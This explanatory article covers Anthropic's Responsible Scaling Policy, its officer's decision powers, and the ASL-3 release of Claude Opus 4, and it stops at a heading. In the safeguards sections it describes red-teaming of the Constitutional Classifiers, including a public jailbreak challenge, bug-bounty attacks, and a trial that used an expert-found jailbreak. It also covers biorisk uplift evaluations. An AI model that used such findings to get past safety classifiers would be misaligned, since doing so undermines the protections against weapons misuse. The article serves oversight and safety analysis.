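# Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and the 2025 decision to release Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3

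## The policy and the officer's powers before Claude Opus 4 (September 2023 to May 2025)

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company that develops the Claude models. On 22 May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections than it had applied to any earlier model. It made that decision under its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary policy on which safeguards a model needs before Anthropic trains it further or releases it. The policy gave the decision jointly to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a designated employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who at that time was Jared Kaplan.

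Anthropic writes this policy, applies it and can amend it, so its force depends heavily on who inside the company holds which powers. The first version took effect on 19 September 2023. Version 2.0, a thorough revision, followed on 15 October 2024, and two smaller revisions followed in the spring of 2025. Version 2.2, which among other things narrowed the required protection against theft by insiders, took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the release of Opus 4.

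### Thresholds and standards

The policy concerns catastrophes, which Anthropic (2023) defined in version 1.0 as large-scale devastation that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. Examples include thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Misinformation, bias and other lesser harms fall under separate rules.

A Capability Threshold is a level of model ability, set in advance, at which existing safeguards stop being adequate. An ASL Standard is the set of safeguards Anthropic must then have in place. Anthropic modelled the ASLs loosely on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous biological materials. In 2023 the company also used ASLs to label models, but since October 2024 "ASL-3" has referred only to safeguards.

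Each Standard includes deployment measures to guard against misuse of the model and security measures to guard against theft of its weights. The weights are the trained numbers that make up a model, and anyone who steals them can run it without safeguards. ASL-2 was the baseline for every Anthropic model before Opus 4. For deployment, it requires a usage policy, training the model to refuse harmful requests, automated detection of misuse, and a bounty for anyone who reports a universal jailbreak (a prompting method that reliably gets past the safeguards across a field of harmful questions). Its security measures must stop most opportunistic attackers.

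ASL-3 requires considerably more. The deployment safeguards must withstand persistent attempts to misuse the dangerous capability, with several layers of defence, expert attempts to break them, continuous monitoring and fast repair. The security safeguards must protect the weights against most attackers, including organised criminals, terrorist groups and corporate spies, but state programmes that specifically target Anthropic are out of scope. Both sets of requirements describe outcomes and leave the means open, so someone has to judge whether the evidence is sufficient. Anthropic set no number of testing hours and no pass mark for the attempts to break the deployment safeguards, reasoning that a sensible pass mark depends on how good the monitoring and repair are.

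The threshold that mattered for Opus 4 is CBRN-3, named after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a model reaches it when it can significantly help people with a basic science or engineering background obtain, produce or deploy such weapons. Anthropic measures this help, called uplift, by comparing what would-be attackers could achieve with full access to the model and what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023. It assumes they have funding and up to a year, but no specialised expertise at the start.

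The fixed year stops the baseline from rising with each new model. If Anthropic compared each model with whatever was available on its release date, every generation would look like a small step, however large the total increase. As a related safeguard, Version 1.0 had already excluded other companies' language models from the baseline, because counting them could start a "race to the bottom".

The definition is still far from exact. Anthropic concedes in footnotes that the comparison is hard to make in practice and that it was uncertain where to draw the line. It also keeps a confidential list of the specific capabilities that worry it. The wording varies within the document too. In the summary of the thresholds, the model must help people to create or obtain "and" deploy a weapon. The detailed appendix says "or", so a model that helps with only one stage could meet the threshold there but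 not in the summary.

### From record-keeper to decision-maker

The RSO had a limited role in September 2023. Version 1.0 of the policy made a designated member of staff responsible for ensuring that the company carried out its commitments properly. Each quarter the RSO reported on progress and deficiencies to the Board of Directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body outside Anthropic's management. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* lists the Trust's first five trustees, who served one-year terms and included the heads of the RAND Corporation and the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The RSO had no power to approve a release. Even for an emergency in which a model overshot a safety level during training, the policy called for a meeting of stakeholders, including the chief executive and the head of information security, and did not name the RSO.

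The October 2024 revision changed the RSO's role because it changed the kind of decision Anthropic had to make. Under version 1.0, a model that crossed a test threshold triggered a set response, though Anthropic could still conclude after analysis that the test had been overly conservative. Under version 2.0, Anthropic's staff instead use all the available evidence to make an overall argument that a model is far enough from the threshold. Anthropic explained that its best tests changed too often for the Board to approve them in advance. The new version made the chief executive and the RSO responsible for accepting or rejecting the staff's argument.

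Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, took office with this revision. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) introduced him as the successor to Sam McCandlish, the chief technology officer, who had held the post for the first year. Both men, the only two people to hold the post up to May 2025, were co-founders of the company. Anthropic also advertised a new position, Head of Responsible Scaling, to coordinate the many teams that the policy involves.

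Section 7.1 of version 2.2 gives the RSO seven duties, in the same words that Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had used in version 2.0:

1. to propose updates to the policy to the Board as needed;
2. to approve training and deployment decisions on the basis of the capability and safeguards assessments;
3. to review major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy;
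4. to oversee implementation, including the allocation of sufficient resources;
5. to receive and address reports of possible noncompliance;
6. to notify the Board promptly of any noncompliance that poses material risk;
7. to make judgment calls on how to interpret and apply the policy.

Under a footnote to the seventh duty, Anthropic will follow the judgment of the RSO or the chief executive where the policy is unintentionally ambiguous, and will try to clarify the wording in the next update. Other passages let the RSO order a full assessment of a model that would not otherwise need one, and restrict further training of a model that falls just below a threshold.

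Few competitors had a comparable post. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the safety policies of twelve companies, and Anthropic received 75% on the question of a dedicated executive risk officer. G42, Cohere and Microsoft each received 25% for mentioning a related role, and the median score was zero.

### The decision as the policy prescribes it

The procedure starts with a check on whether a model is "notably more capable" than the last one that Anthropic fully assessed. A model meets this standard if its test performance matches a fourfold increase in effective compute (training computation, adjusted for better algorithms), or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods have accumulated. It then gets a comprehensive assessment, in which staff map how someone could use it to cause a catastrophe, test for the skills this would take, and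 forecast how much better the model might do before the next round. They must also try hard to draw out its abilities, using versions without safety training, because a refusal can hide knowledge that someone who stole or jailbroke the model could get.

Anthropic puts the results in a Capability Report, along with its argument that the model is sufficiently far below the threshold and its recommendations on release. The chief executive and the RSO "make the ultimate determination" on whether Anthropic has established this, and they settle any questions about deployment. Internal teams and outside experts give feedback on the report, but the policy does not firmly commit Anthropic to getting it before the decision. The feedback is generally meant to improve later assessments, and the chief executive and the RSO will "likely" ask for it beforehand only on high-stakes issues.

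If the two executives choose to go ahead, they share the decision, the report and the feedback with the Board and the LTBT before release. The policy gives neither body a vote on the decision and sets no waiting period in which they could object. The Board does approve changes to the policy itself, after consulting the LTBT.

Anthropic included no rule for cases where the two disagree. Since approving deployment decisions is one of the RSO's duties, the natural reading is that either can block a release. But this is an inference, and the footnote on ambiguities weakens it, because the missing rule is arguably an unintentional ambiguity, which either person's judgment could resolve. The policy also does not specify who appoints the RSO or who can remove one. An RSO's veto is weaker if the other decision-maker can replace them, and outsiders cannot tell from the text whether Kaplan was in that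 position.

The most demanding part of the procedure is that Anthropic must treat a model as having passed the threshold unless it can show that the model is sufficiently below it. Anthropic must then move to the ASL-3 safeguards and run a follow-up assessment to confirm that ASL-4 is unnecessary. The tests used to show that a model is below the threshold are rule-out evaluations. A good result supports that claim, but a bad or unclear one does not prove that the model is above the threshold. Anthropic wrote that, for a substantial period, it might be unable to show either that its models were close to a threshold or that they were sufficiently below it.

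A second determination covers the safeguards. Staff argue in a Safeguards Report that the safeguards meet the required Standard. The chief executive and the RSO again decide, and inform the Board and the LTBT. They must renew the approval at least once a year. If the case for the safeguards fails, Anthropic must restrict deployment and further scaling. But the same two people may approve interim measures that give the same level of assurance and are quicker to put in place, such as blocking certain answers or switching to a weaker model for certain subjects.

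### Objections and checks

As soon as version 2.0 appeared, critics noticed how much it left to the judgment of the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary from October 2024, accepted that a company cannot fix the exact safeguards years ahead. It argued that procedural checks are therefore very important, and objected that the protocol "isn't much more than CEO and RSO decide". It called for strong third-party auditing. An Anthropic employee replied that no outside organisation was then able to do this. The critic answered that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, was interested in trying and had previously lacked the necessary access, which Anthropic could provide.

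A commenter in the discussion of *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* made a sharper criticism, writing that the trigger for stronger safeguards now rested on the "personal judgment" of Amodei and Kaplan, and that a chief executive has an enormous incentive to release models. Another participant pointed out that the two executives rule only on a report that already argues that a model is below the threshold. They can veto a favourable finding, but they cannot clear a model that their staff could not clear. The critic withdrew that part of the complaint, along with a mistaken claim that version 1.0 had required tests specified in advance, but maintained that an opaque internal process had replaced a more objective trigger.

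The reply is right about the order of steps but less reassuring about incentives, because the staff who write the report work for the people who judge it, and the deciding standard, "sufficiently" far below, has no numerical definition. The commenter accused mainly the chief executive of conflicting interests, but the charge also applies to some degree to Kaplan, a co-founder who ran the company's science while judging whether its products were safe to release.

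Version 2.2 contains several checks on the officer. Employees can report suspected breaches anonymously, through a channel that Anthropic had opened by May 2024, according to *Anthropic reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy*. Because these reports go to the RSO, the policy also requires a route to one or more Board members for complaints about the officer's own conduct, and protection against retaliation. Regular staff receive summaries of the Capability and Safeguards Reports, and a smaller group sees nearly complete versions. Anthropic also promises to publish summaries when it releases a model, and to notify the US government when a model needs more than ASL-2. The later text drops an older check, the quarterly implementation report to the Board and the LTBT. Instead, the RSO regularly updates the Board, but not the LTBT, on noncompliance.

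Anthropic undertook to commission a third-party review roughly once a year, the only check in which outsiders examine the process as a whole. The reviewers would assess whether the company had followed its main procedural commitments, not whether its decisions were right. There is no public record of such a review, including in Anthropic's log of policy versions and updates, which has entries up to 14 August 2026. One may have taken place privately, since the policy does not expressly require the company to publish the result.

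The log does contain a 2024 review by Anthropic of its own conduct. The company found that it had finished one round of tests three days late, replaced some placeholder tests without updating the policy, and run some evaluations without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. In one domain, it had not designed its tests to establish the safety margin that version 1.0 called for. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. The admissions are specific enough to be useful, but the company chose what to examine and graded the result itself. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) reported in December 2024 that its expert panel found Anthropic's governance structure promising. The panel still wanted third parties to validate compliance at every company it graded, because it doubted that any of them could resist profit pressure without independent oversight.

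## How Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4 might need ASL-3 (February to May 2025)

The decision on Opus 4 grew out of concerns about an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In mid-February 2025, days before the planned release, senior safety staff warned Amodei that without the right safeguards the model might help people make biological weapons, Bloomberg Businessweek reported on 19 May 2025. Members of the Frontier Red Team, which tests Anthropic's models for dangerous abilities, were at a security conference in California. They ran tests from a hotel room with outside biosecurity experts, while Amodei joined by video. The staff offered to work through the night and finish within 72 hours, but Amodei replied that they would do a poor job that way and told them to take longer. After almost a week they concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it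 a little late, under ASL-2. Amodei called the delay "painful". The magazine's account of the episode does not mention Kaplan, although the policy made him the other decision-maker.

According to the *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, the document on testing and release that accompanied the model, the first results showed "complex patterns", so the Frontier Red Team went through several extra rounds of argument with the Alignment Stress Testing team, whose job is to criticise its conclusions. Anthropic found the model far enough below the ASL-3 thresholds, but it also reported some uplift in trials with human participants and a "substantial probability" that its next model might require ASL-3. In March, Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that the latest model "isn't ASL-3 yet, but it's getting there", according to The Singju Post's transcript, *The Future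 of U.S. AI Leadership with Dario Amodei of Anthropic*.

After the 3.7 Sonnet launch, Anthropic decided to give its next top model stricter protections even if it had not yet established that the model needed them. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company made this decision because it wanted to be ready before the protections became compulsory and expected to need practice refining them.

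Because Anthropic was already building the safeguards, a worrying test result for Opus 4 was less likely to delay its release, so staff had less reason to play one down. Anthropic could also release the model without settling the difficult question of whether it had crossed the threshold.

### How the assessment ran

Anthropic assessed Opus 4 together with a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the two models, staff tested many snapshots, or versions saved during training, some with the usual safety training and some without. Different snapshots did best in different fields. The Frontier Red Team included all their scores in the Capability Report, so a strong result from an early snapshot counted even if the final version did worse.

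The Alignment Stress Testing team then critiqued the report, and Anthropic consulted outside experts on the final results. Kaplan and Amodei received the report and the critique and made the determination, as the policy requires. The Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust also received the report. Anthropic does not date the determination in the system card.

Two government bodies, the US AI Safety Institute and the UK AI Security Institute, also tested Opus 4 before release. Anthropic promised them a minimally redacted copy of the Capability Report but did not publish their findings in the system card.

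Although the threshold covers four kinds of weapon, nearly all the published evidence concerns biology. Anthropic did not run its own tests for chemical weapons risk and relied on the two institutes to analyze it. For nuclear and radiological weapons, it relied on the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which shares only general results with the company, and Anthropic does not publish them.

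### The biological evidence

The main scored tests gave a mixed picture:

| Test | Anthropic's lines | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial, average score (25% without Claude) | see uplift | 63% | 42% |
| Planning trial, uplift | acceptable up to 2.8 times; significant added risk from 5 times | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
| Long virology task 1 | ruled out below 0.5; ruled in above 0.8 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
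| Long virology task 2 | same | 0.72 | 0.635 |
| Knowledge questions answered better than experts | 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |

The planning trial matched the wording of the threshold most closely, because it compared people who had the model with people who did not. Groups of 8 to 10 participants had up to two days to write a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the others could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte, a consulting firm, graded the plans against a detailed rubric. On the same rubric, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had given an uplift of 1.53 times.

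Opus 4's figure of 2.53 is just under the acceptable limit of 2.8. With the control group averaging 25%, the Opus 4 group would have reached the limit if it had averaged 70%. It averaged 63%, and Anthropic reported a spread of 13 points either way. Opus 4 would also have reached the limit if the control group, whose score had a spread of its own, had averaged 22.5%. Each group had at most ten people, so a few better or worse plans could have moved the result across the limit.

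The upper threshold was less useful, so the trial could do more to rule out a dangerous level of uplift than to confirm one. The threshold was five times the control group's score of 25%, or 125%, which no model could have reached. Anthropic gave an alternative, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If this means an assisted score of 80%, Opus 4 was 17 points short. If it means a gain of 80 points over the control group, no model could have reached that either.

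The trial also tested written plans rather than laboratory work. Anthropic called such trials substantially weaker stand-ins for a real attack, which also requires materials, persistence and practical skill. It kept a similar limit anyway, to be conservative. Every plan contained critical failures, including those written with Opus 4.

In the two long virology tasks, the models worked as agents, using software tools to complete a chain of steps, all of which had to be right. Anthropic had said that a score between 0.5 and 0.8 called for further evaluation and that a higher score would rule a model in. Opus 4's best score in five attempts at the first task was 0.83. Anthropic wrote that Opus 4's results increased its concern, but did not explain why this score didn't rule the model in. Possible reasons are that the best of five attempts may overstate a model's typical performance, that Opus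 4 scored below 0.8 on the second task, and that Anthropic generally expects proof that a model has crossed a threshold to come from trials with people. Still, the result made it very hard to argue that Opus 4 was sufficiently far below CBRN-3.

On the knowledge questions, by contrast, Opus 4 did slightly worse than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, beating the experts on 17 of 33 rather than 18. Anthropic considered these scores unreliable because they depended on human graders. Some other tests added little evidence. Opus 4 beat the expert average on a set of virology questions with images, but so had 3.7 Sonnet. It reached human level on three of the four parts of a public laboratory benchmark, but Anthropic's threshold required all four. No model completed a test of whether it could evade the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders.

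Anthropic also asked Deloitte's biosecurity specialists to question the models for three days. The exercise had no pass mark, and the specialists judged whether releasing a model without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk of harm. For Opus 4, they noted substantially increased risk in some parts of the process of acquiring a weapon. The model still did poorly in other important parts, and it made errors that would have stopped many attackers. Several outside testers reported that Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before.

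### Why the two models got different standards

Anthropic concluded that it could neither rule out ASL-3 risks for Opus 4 nor establish that the model had crossed the threshold. It seems right that it could not rule them out, since the planning result was just under the limit, one virology score was above the rule-in line, and the expert panel was worried. Its conclusion that it could not establish a crossing is more debatable, but the weak knowledge scores and the critical failures in every plan give it some support.

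The case for leaving Sonnet 4 at ASL-2 is less clear than Anthropic made it look. Anthropic wrote that the model's improvements "did not approach" the ASL-3 thresholds of concern, but both of its virology scores were in the middle zone, where Anthropic's rules called for more evaluation. The planning trial used an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4 that Anthropic said was probably less capable than the released model. The uplift of 1.70 also depends on the same uncertain control score. If that score had been 15%, which is within the reported spread, Sonnet 4 would also have reached 2.8.

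Anthropic therefore relied heavily on comparing Sonnet 4 with other models. The Deloitte specialists found it similar to 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had already cleared, and clearly weaker than Opus 4. This is reasonable evidence, but the policy's fixed 2023 baseline was meant to avoid judging each model against the last. Anthropic planned further tests of Sonnet 4 and did not expect them to change the outcome.

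The policy also required Anthropic to confirm that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4. Under a definition Anthropic called preliminary, a model needs ASL-4 if it could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes with biological or similar weapons. One expert spent two days with versions of Opus 4 and found it about as capable as a version of 3.7 Sonnet without safety training. On four of six computational biology tasks, the model scored clearly below the line used to rule out ASL-4. Opus 4 averaged 0.45 on questions requiring creative biological reasoning, against 0.41 for 3.7 Sonnet, but Anthropic treated this as weak evidence because the test had no clear pass mark. A separate threshold concerned automating AI research. None of the four Anthropic researchers who tried Opus 4 on their own work thought it could replace a junior colleague.

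The ASL-4 finding for weapons was therefore based on fewer and weaker tests than the ASL-3 finding. But the results were consistent, with most showing little or no improvement over a model that Anthropic had judged to be far from ASL-4.

### Required or voluntary?

Anthropic's descriptions of the decision are hard to reconcile. In the system card, it called ASL-3 for Opus 4 a "precautionary, provisional action". In the release announcement, it wrote that it had "proactively decided" on the higher standard and that the policy allowed it to err on the side of caution. But in the same announcement, it restated the default rule that it is "required" to strengthen its safeguards if it has not determined that a model is sufficiently far below a threshold. Anthropic had made no such determination for Opus 4.

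On one reading, then, the caution came from the policy, and Kaplan and Amodei had no choice about the standard. Once they accepted that they could not rule out ASL-3 risks, releasing the model under ASL-2 would have broken the policy. They could either apply ASL-3 or hold the model back until they had evidence that ruled out those risks.

On the other reading, Anthropic adopted ASL-3 voluntarily. After the 3.7 Sonnet launch, it chose the higher standard in advance, so it never had to finish the argument for the lower one. Anthropic wrote in the activation report that it was "still evaluating" whether ASL-3 was necessary, and that such questions take longer to answer as models approach a threshold. With more testing, it might have cleared Opus 4 for the lower standard, as it had cleared 3.7 Sonnet after an extra week.

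Anthropic chose to prepare the ASL-3 protections in the spring, but its own rules required it to apply them in May because it wanted to release Opus 4 immediately and could not show that the model was safely below the capability threshold. By stressing the voluntary part, Anthropic made the decision sound more generous than it was.

The distinction also affects how Anthropic could reverse the decision. In the announcement, the company reserved the right to remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that Opus 4 "has not surpassed" the threshold. The default rule also requires a margin, so a model just below the threshold would meet the announcement's condition but not the default rule's.

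### What the two deciders said

Kaplan explained the decision to TIME magazine on the day of the release. Perrigo, in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, quotes him as saying that when the company is unsure whether it can rule out the risk of helping a novice terrorist, "we want to bias towards caution". He added: "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky". The model was close enough to being risky that Anthropic could not rule it out. His explanation matches the system card and mixes the same two readings, since a bias towards caution sounds like a preference, while a failure to rule out the risk triggers a duty.

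Kaplan went further than the card elsewhere in the interview, saying that someone could try to synthesise something like COVID or a more dangerous flu, and that Anthropic's modelling suggested "this might be possible". The published results do not include that modelling. In the card, Anthropic says only that it uses a probabilistic model to estimate how test results translate into real-world uplift, and that it is still unsure of the answer. Kaplan had also told the magazine earlier in May, "We really don't want to impact customers", which fairly summarises the pressure on him. TIME introduced him as Anthropic's chief scientist and did not mention that he was the Responsible Scaling Officer.

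Amodei's known remarks from these months predate the release and concern the approach to ASL-3 and the February delay. Anthropic's account of the determination does not quote him, and he is not known to have publicly explained his own reasons for it.

Anthropic has not published the most important documents, the full Capability Report and the Alignment Stress Testing team's critique, and it withheld some thresholds and results as too sensitive. It describes the determination as a joint one by Kaplan and Amodei and does not give either man's separate view. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the critics agreed with the Frontier Red Team, whether Kaplan or Amodei had doubts, or whether one of them persuaded the other. Anthropic has a good reason to keep some of this secret, since the details could help an attacker, but that reason hardly applies to saying whether the two executives and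 the internal critics agreed.

### Later evidence on the threshold

More than three months after the release, Anthropic had still not said whether Claude Opus 4 had reached the CBRN-3 threshold. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), dated 5 September, again called the ASL-3 decision precautionary and said the company could no longer confidently rule out uplift to people with basic scientific training. It also described a 2024 laboratory pilot in which eight people attempted basic biology procedures, some with a version of Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic saw no uplift, but all the participants did surprisingly well, which suggested that practical skill might be a lower barrier than many experts believed. The company was co-sponsoring a larger study through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

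The description fits a trial that the Forum helped to fund, with results published in February 2026. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted five tasks representing the stages of producing a virus, using non-hazardous substitutes. The AI group had no advantage on the main measure, completion of the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

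The secondary results were somewhat more favourable to the models. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant in the full sample. Its members also tended to get further through the steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the fact and estimated that AI help multiplied the chance of success in a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The top of that range is slightly below Anthropic's limit of 2.8, but Anthropic's ratio is based on marks for a written plan rather than success at a laboratory task.

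*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI had a much larger effect on computer-based work, raising novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, although it made no clear difference on a long virology test. Together with the laboratory trial, this suggests that tests on paper or on a screen, like most of those Anthropic used in 2025, can overstate the practical help a novice gets.

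The laboratory trial provides little evidence about Opus 4 specifically. At the start, participants could choose among Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and models from Google and OpenAI, all without safety classifiers (separate filters that block dangerous exchanges). GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available during the study. Claude models generated only about a quarter of the text, and Hong and colleagues gave no separate result for Opus 4. So few people finished the central tasks that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants had 39 sessions of four hours each, while Anthropic's threshold is based on a funded attacker with up to a year.

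Kaplan and Amodei could not have used these results, because the trial began a month after the release. The findings make it less likely that Opus 4 had crossed CBRN-3, but they do not show that it was far enough below that threshold. Under the policy's default rule, Anthropic could not have returned the model to ASL-2 on this evidence alone.

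## How Anthropic judged its ASL-3 safeguards sufficient (May 2025)

Once Anthropic had decided to treat Claude Opus 4 as needing ASL-3, Amodei and Kaplan had to decide whether the company's protections met that standard. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) calls for a Safeguards Report on each part of the standard. The company published one in redacted form, Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which covers misuse of the released model. The public account of protections against theft of the weights is a shorter chapter in the activation report. Neither document includes the date of the two executives' decision or their reasons.

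### What "robust" had to mean

The ASL-3 deployment standard requires Anthropic to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the dangerous capability. Anthropic took this to mean it had to identify the most likely ways AI could help people obtain and use CBRN weapons, and put "significant obstacles" in the way.

Anthropic acknowledged that the policy could be read more strictly, as requiring it to guard against every path to harm, however unlikely, or to make its safeguards 100% effective against the threats it had identified. It argued that the policy does not set a standard that high, and that the rules on monitoring and rapid repair assume some attacks will succeed. Anthropic also thought the policy's description of itself as "proportional" and "iterative" ruled out measures whose burdens far outweigh their benefits. It added that almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak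 when it made the commitment, and that the standard was meant to change that.

These are good arguments against the two extreme readings, but the policy's text supports a reading between them. One of its seven criteria calls for testing to show that realistic attackers are "highly unlikely" to be able to consistently extract information that greatly increases their ability to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's reading is less demanding than this criterion, because an obstacle can be significant and still leave a determined attacker with a fair chance. The appeal to the original purpose is also hard to check, because the ASL-3 text never mentions universal jailbreaks. Anthropic's refusal to set a numerical target is easier to defend, since there are no real-world statistics to base one on.

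Interpreting the policy is one of the RSO's duties, but Anthropic presents this reading as its own and does not say who chose it. If Kaplan and Amodei approved the safeguards based on the report, they at least accepted the reading.

Anthropic also assumed that attackers without expertise would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so it concentrated on universal jailbreaks that leave the model's answers detailed and accurate. It provisionally set aside attackers who get a good plan quickly and then carry it out without the model, though it conceded that it had no confident view of how likely they were. The assumption fits poorly with the capability assessment, because participants in the planning trial that helped to put Opus 4 under ASL-3 had at most two days with the model.

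### The protections

The main new defence was Constitutional Classifiers, language models that check what users send and what Claude writes in real time. To train them, Anthropic described prohibited, borderline and clearly acceptable uses and generated artificial examples of each.

Anthropic disclosed in a footnote to the activation report that the classifiers at first covered only biological weapons. For the other weapons under CBRN-3, it relied mainly on older protections, such as training Opus 4 to refuse. Leaving those weapons out is consistent with Anthropic's reading of the standard only if biological weapons account for most of the risk. Anthropic may have had good reasons to think they do, but it did not publish the details of its threat analysis.

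Several slower measures supported the classifiers:

- **Later monitoring.** More powerful classifiers look for jailbreaks after the event. They can afford to be slower and more thorough, but cannot stop an exchange in progress.
- **Bug bounty.** Anthropic pays $1,500 to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak. At 50 hours of skilled work, the top reward comes to $520 an hour.
- **Outside intelligence.** Contractors watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen login keys.
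- **Vetted exemptions.** Organisations with a legitimate need can use the model without the real-time blocking, after a manual check of their standing, security and record of compliance.
- **Rapid repair.** Anthropic expected to fix many weaknesses within 1 to 10 days, though fundamental ones could take weeks or months.

Anthropic had some evidence for the last claim. It used a language model to generate variations on known attacks, retrained a classifier on them, and tried it on attacks that testers made later. The attacks' success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took under an hour and evaluating it took another hour or two, although deploying it could take days. The new classifier also blocked more questions by mistake, with false alarms on one set of advanced biology questions rising from 17.9% to 21.5%.

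### How well they held up in tests

In a public challenge, people tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four got answers to all eight. Anthropic estimated that each of the four needed at least 33 hours, with an average of 50. Even after seven successes, the last question took at least three more hours. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) had earlier reported that 405 invited testers made more than 3,000 hours of attempts without finding a universal jailbreak that drew out answers nearly as detailed as an unguarded model's.

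The challenge showed that a skilled few could break the classifiers, though most people would find it hard. But Anthropic ran it on a different system from the one it released. The challenge classifiers targeted chemical rather than biological weapons, and the ones released with Opus 4 were smaller and tuned to block fewer innocent requests. Anthropic warned that the released classifiers might therefore be less robust, that people might get answers to some dangerous questions more easily than to those in the tests, and that attackers would get better with experience.

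To bridge the gap, Anthropic ran automated tests on the classifiers it was preparing to release:

| Test material | Share blocked |
|---|---|
| WMDP, a public set of questions related to weapons of mass destruction | 64.6% |
| VCT, a public set of virology questions | 72.3% |
| Anthropic's own trial of planning a biological attack | 100% |
| About 10,000 disguised versions of 25 harmful biology questions | 99.7% |
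| Successful attacks from an earlier bug bounty | 98.3% (earlier system: 93.1%) |

The two lowest figures are less worrying than they look, because both public sets leave out the most hazardous questions and Anthropic did not intend to block everything in them. The two jailbreak tests are more relevant, but they used attacks that Anthropic already knew about. A high score therefore shows that the new classifiers work against past attacks, but is weaker evidence that they would work against future ones.

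Anthropic also argued that a successful jailbreak often makes the model's answers worse. In the public challenge, jailbroken answers scored lower on average than those from a model without safeguards on seven of the eight questions. Anthropic noted that this was partly because participants moved on as soon as they had a passing score.

A small trial gave better evidence. Anthropic divided 24 people with scientific backgrounds but no biology experience into three equal groups and asked them to plan how to acquire a virus. One group had only internet search tools, another had an unguarded model, and the third had a guarded model and a tool that applied a jailbreak an expert had found. The group with the guarded model did no better than the group with only search tools, and the group with the unguarded model did significantly better than both. With eight people in each group, the trial could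 easily have missed a moderate benefit. Technical faults also disrupted the guarded-model group's work, though Anthropic gave it an extra day to compensate. Anthropic cautioned that the result might not hold for other jailbreaks. Its bounty and other testing had found a few that might be effective, but it said it had effective fixes for all of them.

Based on all this, Anthropic forecast that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. This was the closest it came to a measurable definition of adequate protection. It published no calculation behind the forecast, which allows for roughly 36 to 73 such days a year. An attacker who needs steady help for weeks would struggle if those days were scattered over the year, but could get enough help if they were consecutive. Rapid repair makes a long run less likely, except for the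 fundamental weaknesses that Anthropic expected to take weeks or months to fix.

Anthropic judged other routes unlikely, including a privately discovered jailbreak, a purchase on the black market, abuse of an exemption, and harmless-looking questions that add up to dangerous help. It said the last was unlikely because it had designed the classifiers to block such attempts, but that describes an aim more than a test result.

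The published evidence supports the claim that Anthropic had put significant obstacles in the way of biological misuse. It gives much less support to the stronger finding that such misuse was "highly unlikely" to succeed, and hardly any to a finding about the other kinds of weapon. Kaplan and Amodei may have seen more evidence, since the internal version contains material on threats and on partners' systems that Anthropic did not publish.

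### Protecting the weights

Anthropic reported more than 100 new controls for the ASL-3 security standard. Employees who need access to the model weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and their access expires automatically. Company devices run only approved software. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are very large files, a low enough limit would give staff time to notice a theft. This control was still "preliminary" at release, and Anthropic expected to reach low enough limits only over time.

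Anthropic's policy anticipated that about 5–10% of employees would work on security and related tasks. In May 2025 the figure was 5.2%, just within the range. A year earlier, in its reflections on the policy, Anthropic had said that around 8% of staff worked in "security-adjacent areas" and that it expected the share to grow. The two figures may be based on different definitions, and the security team could have grown even as its share fell if the company grew faster.

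Outside auditors had reviewed the initial design of the controls and suggested important improvements, but Anthropic did not publish their findings. The company's list of remaining work included reducing "exceptions and bypasses" to the controls, so some gaps remained at release. Outsiders cannot judge how serious those gaps were.

### The insider amendment

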